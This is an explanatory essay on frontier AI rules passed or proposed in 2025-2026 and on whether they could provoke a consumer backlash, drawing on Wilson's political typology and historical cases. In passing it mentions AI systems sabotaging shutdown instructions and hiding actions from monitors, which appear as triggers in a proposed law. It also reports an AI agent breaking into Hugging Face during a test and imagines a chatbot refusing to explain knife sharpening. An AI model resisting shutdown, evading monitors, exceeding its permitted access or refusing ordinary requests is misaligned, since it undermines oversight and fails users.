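# Frontier AI regulation and the risk of a mass consumer backlash

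## What is a frontier AI rule, and what is a mass backlash?

Frontier AI regulation means the enacted and proposed laws that apply to frontier developers, the companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and California's law in January 2026. The strictest American bills appeared only in November and December 2026.

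Legislators considering such rules expect opposition from the companies, but they may also face opposition from the people who use the products. If a rule made chatbots more expensive, worse or unavailable, users could turn against the rule and the politicians who voted for it. A mass backlash is opposition by large numbers of ordinary people that is strong enough to threaten the policy with repeal or its sponsors with defeat. How likely this is depends a great deal on the rule. A duty to publish a safety plan and an order to stop training a model are both called AI regulation, but there is little reason to expect the public to react to them in the same way.

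### Who counts as a frontier developer

Legislators usually use numerical thresholds to decide which developers a frontier AI rule covers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Utah's HB 286, which failed early in 2026, had the same threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year.

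The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous AI system shut down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing power at US cloud prices and the company that operates it and offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A start-up that spent $300 million on training and sold $200 million of access would not be covered. Neither, probably, would a firm that earns billions from an app running on another company's model. Academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

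Press accounts name only a few remaining companies. 24 Kanal's *Смертельна кнопка для нейромереж*, a Ukrainian news report, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a separate Senate proposal on the most advanced models. These are journalists' readings, and outsiders cannot easily check how much a company earns from a particular system, so the true number might be three or six, but surely not fifty.

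Few firms does not mean few people, though. At an illustrative price of $20 a month, $500 million a year is what about 2.1 million subscribers pay. The bill reaches only systems that outsiders already use and pay for, so any order under it would land on a product with a large clientele. (It might even miss the incident that prompted it. In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but the breach began inside a structured test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents in structured testing.)

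### Five kinds of rule

Reporting rules are the lightest. A developer has to publish safety plans, disclose test results or report incidents, and may then release any model it chooses. The main American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States*). New York's RAISE Act is also a reporting rule, and the EU's duties mostly are too. The EU requires documentation for general-purpose models, plus risk assessment and incident reports for the most powerful ones. Chatbot users would probably notice no difference under SB 53.

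Testing and audit rules require outside evaluation of developers but don't let the government block a release. Illinois's SB 315, which legislators passed in May 2026, will require developers to undergo an independent compliance audit every year from 2028. The federal government has so far relied on voluntary versions. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to build a framework in which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reported that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

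Release rules give the government power to approve, delay, block or withdraw a model. Under the proposed American AI Security Act, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The public would therefore usually wait an extra month or two, or longer if the recommendations took time to carry out.

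Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the MONITOR Act, goes further and would create a full licensing regime, in which developers could not release a model without approval. Hashim and colleagues remark that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Their account does not fit easily with the June order's disclaimer, and if they are right, federal practice has already gone well beyond the written rules.

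Product rules change what users encounter, for example by requiring refusals or identity checks, or by causing features to be withheld. Many current examples come from child-safety law and are not specific to frontier developers. In December 2025 a House subcommittee advanced over a dozen bills on online harms to children, including harms from AI chatbots, and some of them would require companies to verify ages or disclose more information, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Oregon and Idaho enacted chatbot laws in 2026 (LexBlog, 2026). Age checks are among the most visible forms of regulation because adults must also prove their age, even to get help with a tax form.

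Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, said at a panel in December 2026 that some services might leave states where compliance becomes too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers represents the industry and has an interest in this forecast, but a rule could plausibly cause users to lose a whole service in this way.

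Development limits restrict the training or running of models. The SAFE AI Act, a House proposal, would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a much milder limit, under which developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to train its successors.

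The Kill Switch Act also belongs in this group. A full shutdown order would go further than withdrawing a model from sale, because the company could not keep running it in-house. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists triggers that include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct. Orders would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell a company to restrict access, cut computing power or disable one capability. They could also require it to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the technology. For many customers, then, an order might make a chatbot temporarily worse rather than shut it off. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

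Real bills combine these kinds of rules. The SAFE AI Act includes four of the five: incident reports, government evaluators inside the companies, a power to block releases, and the limits on growth. If people ever turned against the act, it would matter a lot which clause had affected them.

### What is law in December 2026, and what is not

According to Targeted News Service, Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Other bills are nearly as new. The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, gives the date when the European duties start to apply.

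| Measure | Kind of rule | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Mostly reporting | In effect since 2 August 2025 | The Framework |
| California SB 53 | Reporting | In effect since January 2026 | Tam |
| New York RAISE Act | Reporting | Takes effect in January 2027 | Tam |
| Illinois SB 315 | Testing and audit | Passed in 2026, audits from 2028 | Tam |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Testing, voluntary | In effect | MeriTalk |
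| White House accord | Testing and audit, voluntary | In effect, not binding | Tam |
| FRONTIER Act | Reporting, audit, emergency orders | Introduced 23 July 2026, under revision | Broadband Breakfast |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Development limits | Introduced 23 July 2026, in committee | Broadband Breakfast |
| American AI Security Act | Release | Introduced 10 November 2026, in committee | MeriTalk |
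| SAFE AI Act | Reporting, testing, release, development limits | Discussion draft | Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Introduced 3 December 2026 | Targeted News Service |

The rules in this table that already bind frontier developers are all light, and the strong ones are still bills. The FRONTIER Act falls between them in strength. It would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", but Hashim and colleagues note that it contains no binding federal safety standards.

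As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also have barred states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, now proposes a federal floor that would let stricter state laws survive. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise the same in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). If either proposal prevails, federal law would add to SB 53 and similar state laws rather than replace them.

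None of the federal bills looks close to taking effect. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and unpassed bills lapse with it. Crowell & Moring expect the next Congress to press for legislation but call its scope and timing uncertain, because different parties will control Congress and the White House. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment, so if the bill became law in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028, four months before a presidential election. The power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately.

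### What would count as a mass backlash

Almost any policy has loud opponents, so identifying a mass backlash requires observable signs. The main ones are falling support in repeated polls, large petitions or protests, election losses for a rule's sponsors, and repeal. Each can mislead on its own. A backlash is a change in opinion, and a single poll measures only its level, so the useful evidence comes from asking an identical question before and after a rule starts to affect people. Signing a petition takes a few seconds, and sponsors lose elections for many reasons. Repeal is the outcome legislators fear most, but companies can sometimes win it without any public anger. The case for a backlash becomes persuasive when support drops after people have felt a rule's drawbacks, and lost seats or repeal follow.

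Industry lobbying is different from a mass backlash, and it is currently much more visible. CCIA, the trade group that Schruers leads, wants one national standard to override state AI laws. Its chief economist estimated, using the group's own assumptions, that this would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it tax revenue from faster AI adoption. CCIA also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. Lobbying can also involve proposing legislation. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers in the autumn, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

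Criticism from think tanks is not a backlash either. When the Kill Switch Act appeared, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials were more likely to misuse the power than to use it to stop an emergency. He may be right, but one analyst's objection is not evidence of public opinion.

Utah's HB 286 shows how easily a frontier AI rule can fail without a public backlash. The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill then failed in the Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a June primary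 by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Many things can affect a primary, so the result is weak evidence that voters liked his bill, though somewhat better evidence that they did not punish him for it.

Complaints from a small group of users can look much bigger than they are. If 50,000 people signed a petition to restore a chatbot feature that 100 million people had used, the petition would make headlines but represent only one user in 2,000. Heavy users and programmers will usually notice a change first and complain most. Their complaints are a reason to check what other users think, but can't replace that check.

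A backlash against AI rules is most easily confused with dislike of AI itself, which generally increases support for rules. A voter who is angry about a data centre, for example, is more likely to want another rule than to want one repealed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in an exit poll at the 2026 midterm elections said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. They read the result as something like a mandate to act on AI policy.

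A rule is more likely to provoke a mass backlash if many people feel its costs and blame the rule for them. Some costs stay within the company, so it helps to ask, as the political scientist James Q. Wilson did, whether a policy's costs fall on a few or on many. Other costs reach the public in amounts too small to notice. Rules also vary enormously in traceability, meaning how easily people can connect a cost to a particular government decision. On 30 November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic would voluntarily delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). A customer waiting for that model would have trouble telling such a delay from one that a law required. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a developer would have to notify affected users of an emergency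 order where possible, so a customer who lost a service that way would probably know whom to blame.

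## Where do frontier AI rules fall in Wilson's typology?

Wilson thought that the politics of a policy depend largely on who expects to lose from it and who expects to gain. Either group can be small, with a lot at stake for each member, or large, with only a little at stake for each. People mostly organise when they have a lot at stake. Wilson proposed this typology in *Political Organizations* (1973), and had named its four combinations by the time of *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a collection he edited.

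Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, lists examples from the 1973 book. General taxes are a diffuse cost, while a fee that only one industry pays is a concentrated one. Unemployment pay is a diffuse benefit, and a licence to run a television station is a concentrated one. Costs and benefits needn't be financial, since Wilson also counted crime and prestige. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of the 1980 collection, gives the four names:

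| | Diffuse benefits | Concentrated benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse costs | Majoritarian politics | Client politics |
| Concentrated costs | Entrepreneurial politics | Interest-group politics |

In majoritarian politics, a policy's costs and benefits are both spread across nearly everyone. Social security fits this category because Wilson classed it as a diffuse benefit and most workers pay the taxes that fund it. No small group has a special reason to fight over such a policy, so the outcome depends mainly on general opinion about what government should do.

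Interest-group politics sets one organised group against another. Wilson's example was the struggle between unions and employers over what counts as an unfair labour practice. Neither side can win for good, so both keep going to court and looking for allies.

Client politics is quieter. As Wilson recounts in his 1975 essay *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, a powerful association of Union Army veterans pressed Congress for better pensions. In 1890 Congress stopped requiring that a veteran's disability come from military service. The veterans gained a great deal, each taxpayer lost a little, and there was hardly any organised opposition. Groups that benefit in this way have good reason to avoid publicity, since the people who pay might organise if they noticed.

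Entrepreneurial politics is the reverse. A few firms pay heavily so that everyone can be slightly better off, as with the American car-safety laws of the 1960s, which Congress passed over the objections of well-organised businesses. The firms have every reason to fight and the beneficiaries have little reason to turn up, so somebody has to act on their behalf. That person is the entrepreneur, who might be a politician or a campaigner. Melnick, in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), draws on the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold to explain how Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, did it. Nader didn't organise consumers, which would have been nearly impossible. He labelled votes in Congress as for or against consumers, the press spread the labels, and challengers used them against sitting members. (In the 1975 essay Wilson called this pattern "majoritarian", so his own terms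 changed.)

### Placing the five kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Where it starts | What could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | Entrepreneurial | Very little |
| Testing and audit rules | Entrepreneurial | Auditors who profit from the duty |
| Release rules | Entrepreneurial | Long delays, which spread the cost to users |
| Product rules | Majoritarian | A profession that gains from the restriction |
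| Development limits | Entrepreneurial | Length, severity, or the loss of a product in use |

Reporting rules are the easiest to place. The paperwork under SB 53 falls on a handful of companies, while everyone benefits from a somewhat lower chance of disaster. Testing and audit rules look similar, but they also create a new group with a concentrated benefit. Illinois's SB 315 will give audit firms regular work, and so a reason to defend the requirement and want it expanded. These firms are unlikely to become a powerful lobby, though, because there are so few developers to audit.

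Developers bear most of the cost of release rules because they have paid for models they can't yet sell. Their customers wait too, though usually not for long under the American AI Security Act. Delays could grow under the MONITOR Act's licensing regime. One reason to expect this, which DeLong describes from Wilson's 1980 collection, is that officials at the Food and Drug Administration fear approving another thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects, far more than they fear the deaths of patients whom an unapproved drug might have saved. An office that licensed AI models would probably have similar incentives. The public would blame it if it approved a model that helped someone attack a power grid, but few people would notice if a better model arrived four months late.

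Product rules impose diffuse costs from the start. If 100 million adults had to complete an age check, it could take them about 3.3 million hours in total but only two minutes each. The benefits of most child-safety rules are also widespread, so their politics should be roughly majoritarian.

Some product rules would benefit a much narrower group. A ban on legal advice from chatbots, for instance, would protect lawyers' fees at the expense of people who can't afford a lawyer. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, expects doctors, lawyers and teachers to press for this kind of protection over the next 10 to 20 years, according to a summary by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sits. In his example, parents use AI to teach their children at home, school enrolment falls, and the threat to school employees' jobs becomes a political emergency. He thinks officials with power over AI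 models would gradually start to regulate how people use them.

Ball's argument is a forecast, but occupational licensing is a good precedent for it. Wilson counted more than 75 American occupations that required a licence by 1952, usually from a board of people already in the occupation, and he thought this restricted entry and raised prices. He also expected professions to behave like firms. In his introduction to the 1980 collection, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), he reasons that if airlines try to capture their regulator, teachers will try to capture the Department of Education. A reporting rule could therefore begin as entrepreneurial politics and, decades later, become a tool of client politics.

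Development limits are the hardest group to classify because they vary so much. The short waiting period that Amodei has proposed would mostly burden developers. The SAFE AI Act's bounds on the growth of capabilities would first burden the same companies, but strict bounds would also deny the public products that would otherwise have existed. A long pause, as in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, might also burden investors and workers. The costs of a development limit therefore become more diffuse as it gets longer or stricter. Corporate opposition would remain and probably grow, since chipmakers, data-centre builders and businesses that depend on the models would all have a lot to lose.

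### Losing a product and never getting it

For the stronger rules, it matters whether we measure costs against current policy or against no policy at all. Gustavsson found that Wilson didn't make this clear. Suppose Sweden considers cutting a high marginal tax rate from 65 to 60 per cent. Compared with having no income tax, even the lower rate takes from a few people and gives to many. But the people arguing about the cut regard it as a gift to a few at everyone else's expense, because they compare it with the current rate.

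Chatbot users will probably make the same kind of comparison. If so, an order to withdraw a popular model would impose a diffuse cost that people recognise, while a refusal to license it in the first place would not, even though both would deprive the same people of the same product. This is a reason to treat shutdown orders separately from other development limits. A full shutdown of a deployed system would affect all its users on the same day.

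But diffuse costs don't produce a backlash by themselves. By Wilson's reasoning, people who each lose a little are the least likely to organise. For example, Congress set up the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938, and the board was still restricting entry to the airline industry and keeping fares above market rates when Wilson wrote about it in 1975. Passengers could not easily have organised against it, and many had no way of knowing what tickets would have cost without it.

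Diffuse costs will cause a mass backlash only if someone mobilizes consumers against the rule, as Nader mobilized them in favor of regulation. In a passage that Melnick quotes, Arnold argued that politicians take a risk when they ignore inattentive voters, because vague opinions can quickly become intense. A challenger could call a vote for age checks a vote against chatbot users just as easily as Nader called votes anti-consumer.

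Ridicule would make a backlash more likely. DeLong reports that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration got into more trouble for requiring split toilet seats, and for a booklet warning farmers that they might slip on manure, than for anything more important. Such episodes can turn people who normally ignore an agency into opponents. Product rules seem especially vulnerable to ridicule. If a chatbot refused to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife, the refusal would be easy to mock, and anyone could share a screenshot.

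### What entrepreneurial politics should look like

If reporting, testing and short release rules belong to entrepreneurial politics, companies can be expected to organise against them, the public to stay mostly uninvolved, and the rules to be hard to pass without a crisis or a skilled advocate. Wilson also listed a scandal, a very large majority, an unusually vigorous president and media support as circumstances that help such rules pass. He observed that American regulatory laws had come in four waves (1887–1890, 1906–1915, the 1930s and the late 1960s), each under a progressive or liberal president.

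Events so far fit Wilson's typology reasonably well. CCIA has lobbied against state AI laws, and there has been no comparable movement among chatbot users. The Kill Switch Act appeared in the same month as the break-in at Hugging Face that prompted it. But these are only a few cases, and the lack of public opposition to light rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because most people have probably never heard of those rules. Utah's HB 286 also fits imperfectly, since its decisive visible opponent was the White House, not a developer.

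Wilson's conditions would suggest poor prospects for federal bills under the divided government of 2027, but Melnick's history of environmental law makes this less clear. In 1970 President Nixon, a Republican, proposed a clean-air law partly to pre-empt Senator Edmund Muskie, the leading candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. Muskie, at risk of losing the issue to Nixon, then wrote a stricter one that required a 90 per cent cut in emissions from new cars. Divided government can therefore produce competition as well as deadlock, provided both parties think an issue is popular.

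The same episode suggests a risk for supporters of AI rules. Wilson thought that an entrepreneur needs strong moral appeals to build support. He argued that these appeals lead to broad powers or very demanding standards, because a modest response would look inadequate to a crisis and compromise would weaken the moral appeal. A law passed soon after an AI disaster might therefore be much stricter than SB 53. It would still pass through entrepreneurial politics, but its costs would be less likely to stay with a few companies.

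Light rules probably face a different danger, that people will forget about them. Marver Bernstein argued in 1955, in Melnick's summary, that public interest in a new regulator soon fades and the regulator then gradually comes to favour the firms it oversees. Melnick doesn't think this is inevitable, and points out that the Environmental Protection Agency remained in conflict with industry for decades. Still, SB 53 seems considerably more likely to be quietly weakened under pressure from developers than to provoke a revolt by chatbot users.

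### Opponents can change who seems to pay

Wilson's categories depend on who people expect to bear the costs and get the benefits, so a campaign that changes those expectations can change the politics. Environmental campaigners did this very successfully when they told voters that carmakers would pay to eliminate smog. Politicians in New York and New England likewise promoted acid-rain controls whose costs would fall on utilities in the Midwest. Melnick adds that publicity for these causes often hid the costs. AI companies can try the opposite. CCIA's $600 billion estimate, for example, presents a burden on developers as a loss for every taxpayer.

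*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching text from The Political Analyst's Toolkit, drops Wilson's categories on the grounds that the distribution of costs and benefits is partly a result of politics and so can't cleanly explain it. The text instead sorts policies by whether their supporters and opponents are organised, meaning able to reward or punish politicians.

For light rules this substitution makes little difference. The developers are organised and the general public isn't, so the politics are still entrepreneurial. If AI safety groups became strong enough to punish politicians, this would become interest-group politics, but the change would add organised supporters, not a hostile public. There are also limits to what a campaign can make people believe, since someone who hears that SB 53 has ruined chatbots can open one and check.

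Campaigners have much more freedom when people can't check their claims. Nobody can try out a model that a pause prevented, or count the jobs it would have created. Peter Schuck, in a review of Wilson's collection that DeLong cites, asked what happens when no one knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed, as is often the case. This isn't a serious problem for a reporting rule, at least on the cost side, but it makes any cell assigned to an open-ended pause partly a guess.

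### Do the largest developers gain?

A more cynical view is that regulation mainly serves the companies it appears to burden. Wilson noted that large firms can meet compliance costs most easily and that a small bakery might have to sell out to a big one, though he knew of no data measuring the effect. Melnick cites Robert Leone's explanation in *Who Profits* that a rule tends to raise the market price by about the same amount for every producer but raises some producers' costs more than others'. A firm whose costs rise by less than the price then makes more profit.

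Suppose that an audit duty costs any developer $50 million a year and that the price of a subscription rises by $5 a year. If nobody cancelled, a developer with 50 million subscribers would collect an extra $250 million and gain $200 million after paying for the audit. A rival with one million subscribers would collect $5 million and lose $45 million. If the rule drove such rivals out, users would eventually have fewer choices and might pay more. This would be client politics, with the largest developers as the clients.

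In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes another way incumbents can benefit from regulation. The first companies to reach the market are also the first to gain political influence. If a newcomer threatens to overtake them with a different technical approach, they can lobby for standards that favour their own. This gives newcomers a reason to copy the incumbents' technology, so better approaches may go unexplored. Callander, who teaches at Stanford's business school, sees regulation as a race in which policymakers have to learn what rules they need before the industry becomes powerful enough to resist them.

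The two arguments apply to some rules much better than others. Numerical thresholds weaken the argument about compliance costs. At $20 a month, the small rival in the example would earn $240 million a year, so a rule that applied only above $500 million would exempt it. It could raise its price along with everyone else without bearing any compliance costs. A threshold based only on computing power, like the FRONTIER Act's, protects newcomers less, because a well-funded start-up has to cross it to compete at the frontier. Callander's argument applies best to detailed testing standards, which might be written around one company's methods. It applies much less to a duty to publish one's own safety plan. His paper is theoretical and offers no evidence that any particular AI bill came about this way.

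Even clear evidence that incumbents had gained from a rule would not show that they were responsible for it. Melnick uses the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers, who both support closing bars on Sundays, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because it removes competition. Melnick argues that in environmental politics the bootleggers are usually the junior partners, who don't start the policy and can't sustain it for long alone. American makers of ozone-depleting chemicals were slow to endorse the treaty restricting those chemicals. They did so once they saw that they could profit from it, and Congress later taxed the profits away. Companies also sometimes back a bill because they expect regulation anyway and want the version they dislike least. Anthropic's draft bill could be an example of that or an attempt to gain an advantage, and its text alone isn't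 enough to tell which.

The dispute matters less to the likelihood of a mass backlash than it first appears. If the cynics are right, the public faces weaker competition and slightly higher prices, and the firms that benefit have good reason to keep quiet about it. Airline passengers put up with a similar arrangement for decades. Client politics may justify opposing a rule, but it gives little reason to expect a mass backlash.

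### Nobody sees the disaster that did not happen

The main benefit of a frontier AI rule is a lower probability of disaster, which people can't observe. Suppose a rule cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent. Over ten years, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance that it had prevented a catastrophe, and even if it had, nobody would know. The Political Analyst's Toolkit makes a similar point about future victims of gun violence, who can't organise because they don't yet know who they are. If voters feel the costs of a rule but never see its benefits, even small costs might turn them against it.

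This makes a rule harder to pass, but it doesn't mean the public will turn on an existing one. People who buy insurance for years without making a claim don't usually consider the premiums wasted. Public support for environmental laws also lasted, although many of their benefits, such as prevented cancers, were just as invisible. Melnick reports that in 1989 about 70 per cent of Americans agreed that environmental standards could not be too high, regardless of cost. In 1994, the year Republicans won control of Congress, nearly half still said that the laws didn't go far enough, and under a fifth said that they went too far. (It is easy to agree to ignore costs in a poll, so these figures are better evidence of general sympathy than of willingness to pay.) Smaller accidents can also remind people of the risk, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

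Inertia protects existing rules as well. Wilson pointed out that, under the American separation of powers, repealing a programme means getting a new law past the same obstacles that faced the original one. He also thought that people soon take most new government powers for granted. A reporting rule with unseen benefits and costs could therefore survive a long time because no voter has a reason to think about it.

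The argument from invisible benefits is much stronger against a rule with visible costs. If officials shut down a popular chatbot because it might have caused a catastrophe, its users would know exactly what they had lost and would have to trust the government that the shutdown had benefited them. Some would trust it, especially if there had already been a serious accident. But a politician would have an easy argument to mobilise the others with, because officials could never prove that the catastrophe would have happened.

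### Does the cost stay with the developer?

Wilson's typology doesn't show whether a company bears the costs that the law places on it or passes them on. Clean-air campaigners promised that carmakers would pay for cleaner cars, but carmakers get their money from car buyers. A developer facing higher audit costs could accept a lower profit, cut other spending or raise its prices. If it raises its prices, a rule that looked entrepreneurial becomes one with diffuse costs, although the amount per person might still be tiny. An annual audit bill of $50 million, divided among 50 million subscribers, is $1 each per year, or about eight cents a month.

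## Which regulatory costs have provoked mass backlash before?

Nobody is likely to protest over eight cents a month, but the size of a burden only partly explains public anger. People have revolted against rules whose burdens seemed trivial, such as the few seconds it takes to fasten a seat belt, and have put up with others that were much more burdensome. The political scientists R. Douglas Arnold and Eric Patashnik have tried to identify what else makes people angry.

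### How a cost becomes a grievance

Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) sets out when voters who normally ignore Congress might form an opinion about a policy. According to Wikisum's *Arnold*, a page of graduate students' notes that warns they may be inaccurate, this is more likely when the cost is large relative to what people are used to, arrives soon after the decision, falls on people who live near one another, and somebody articulate can complain about it. The notes give the example of a proposed petrol tax of ten cents a gallon, which sounded modest but met furious opposition.

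Traceability also matters, because a painful cost threatens a politician only if voters connect it with that politician's vote. Legislators therefore try to hide the connection, often by burying a painful measure in a huge bill. In *Limiting Policy Backlash*, Patashnik similarly lists low-visibility taxes among the ways to keep a policy alive. Many frontier AI rules would be hard to trace without any such effort, because users deal with a company rather than the government, and they see the company's name on the bill if a chatbot becomes slower or more expensive.

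The evidence that traceability changes votes is mixed. Hamel, in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, compares two job programmes of the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration hired and paid people directly, while the Public Works Administration subsidised private employers. The direct programme won votes for the Democrats, who had created it, and the subsidies had no discernible effect. The study concerns benefits rather than costs, but it does look at real elections. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* reports two survey experiments in which political elites cared about traceability and prospective voters didn't. Legislators may therefore worry about it more than they need to, but people who judge a hypothetical policy in a survey haven't paid anything, so their indifference is weak evidence about people who have.

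*Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* (Patashnik, 2022) defines a policy backlash as widely noticed resistance to an actual or attempted change in the status quo. Patashnik's 2023 book *Countermobilization* argues that a backlash needs motives, means and opportunities, according to SoRelle's (2025) review of the same title. People must believe they are losing something substantial, have the resources to fight, and find politicians or institutions willing to listen. The motives Patashnik lists include concentrated costs, threats to arrangements that people rely on, benefits for people who don't seem to deserve them, and policies that ignore what voters want. He finds that backlashes are rarely wholly spontaneous or wholly contrived.

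SoRelle objects that Patashnik's definition of backlash covers a lot of ordinary politics, such as interest groups defending their money, and suggests reserving the word for reactions to a loss of status. Her objection is fair, since a well-publicised lobbying campaign by three AI developers might count as backlash under Patashnik's definition. But her narrower definition would exclude the consumer revolts that matter most here, in which people mainly lost convenience or a product they liked.

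Patashnik also studied policies that provoked no backlash. One was the American savings and loan bailout, in which the government rescued depositors at failed lenders. It cost taxpayers more than $100 billion, and few of them can have thought it was deserved. But the government spread the cost over years of borrowing and general taxation, and no household received a bill for its share.

### Seat belts, sweeteners and diesel

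From August 1973 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required every 1974-model car in the United States to have an ignition interlock. The car would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts or pulled them out more than four inches. The device worked quite well at first. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a count in six areas found 59 per cent of drivers wearing belts in 1974 models, against 28 per cent in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a light. But NHTSA had done almost no testing with the public. In the one earlier study it had funded, a third of drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car.

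Many drivers disabled the seat-belt interlock. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative campaigner who disabled her own, cited an insurance institute's finding that 41 per cent of drivers of 1974 models had got round it. (The count found the same share of drivers without belts, so the two figures may come from the same data.) In August 1974 the House voted by 339 to 49 for a bill to make the interlock and air bags optional. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, wrote at the time that the public had been complaining to its representatives about the cost of the new safety equipment. Congress then prohibited NHTSA from requiring the interlock. Cars built after February 1975 needed only a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds, which a later study found made no significant difference to belt use.

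Car makers wanted this outcome too. Mother Jones (1977) reported that some congressional staff believed Ford had written the amendment. If it did, winning support was easy because so many drivers already hated the device.

A planned ban on saccharin provoked a backlash in the United States before it could take effect. In March 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, after rats in a Canadian study developed bladder tumours. The ban could not have started before July, but shoppers cleared the shelves within two weeks. Time magazine reported that a customer at one Houston supermarket had asked for 1,000 cases of Sweet'n Low. In some congressional offices, two-thirds of the letters and calls that week were about saccharin. Park (1977), in *Sack Saccharin—Defend Delaney*, counted more than 100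 members of Congress supporting legislation to reverse the decision, even though the FDA thought that saccharin might cause 1,200 cases of bladder cancer a year.

The FDA tried to prevent a panic by explaining that a person would have to drink 800 cans of diet soda a day to match the rats' dose, but this mostly invited jokes and made things worse for the agency. One congressman proposed a label warning that "saccharin is dangerous to your rats' health". In April, as American Heritage recounts, the agency offered to allow saccharin as tablets or powder while keeping it out of prepared food and drink. The offer satisfied no one with influence over the outcome. In October the House voted for an 18-month delay, which a health-policy official quoted in Glass (1977), *Health Officials Respond To Vote on Saccharin Ban*, attributed largely to pressure from constituents. The *Saccharin Study and Labeling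 Act* (1977), which became law on 23 November, delayed the ban and required warning labels. Congress kept extending the delay, and the ban never took effect.

The French fuel-tax protests of 2018 were much larger and angrier. The government had already raised the tax on diesel by more than seven cents a litre that January, and it planned to add 6.5 cents to diesel and 2.9 cents to petrol in January 2019. The planned rise would have cost somebody who used 100 litres of diesel a month about €6.50 a month, roughly eighty times the monthly audit charge in the earlier example. On 17 November more than 280,000 people, many in the yellow safety vests that gave the movement its name, blocked roads and roundabouts across the country. In polls, around 70 per cent of the public sympathised with them. The government suspended the increase on 4 December and abandoned it a day later.

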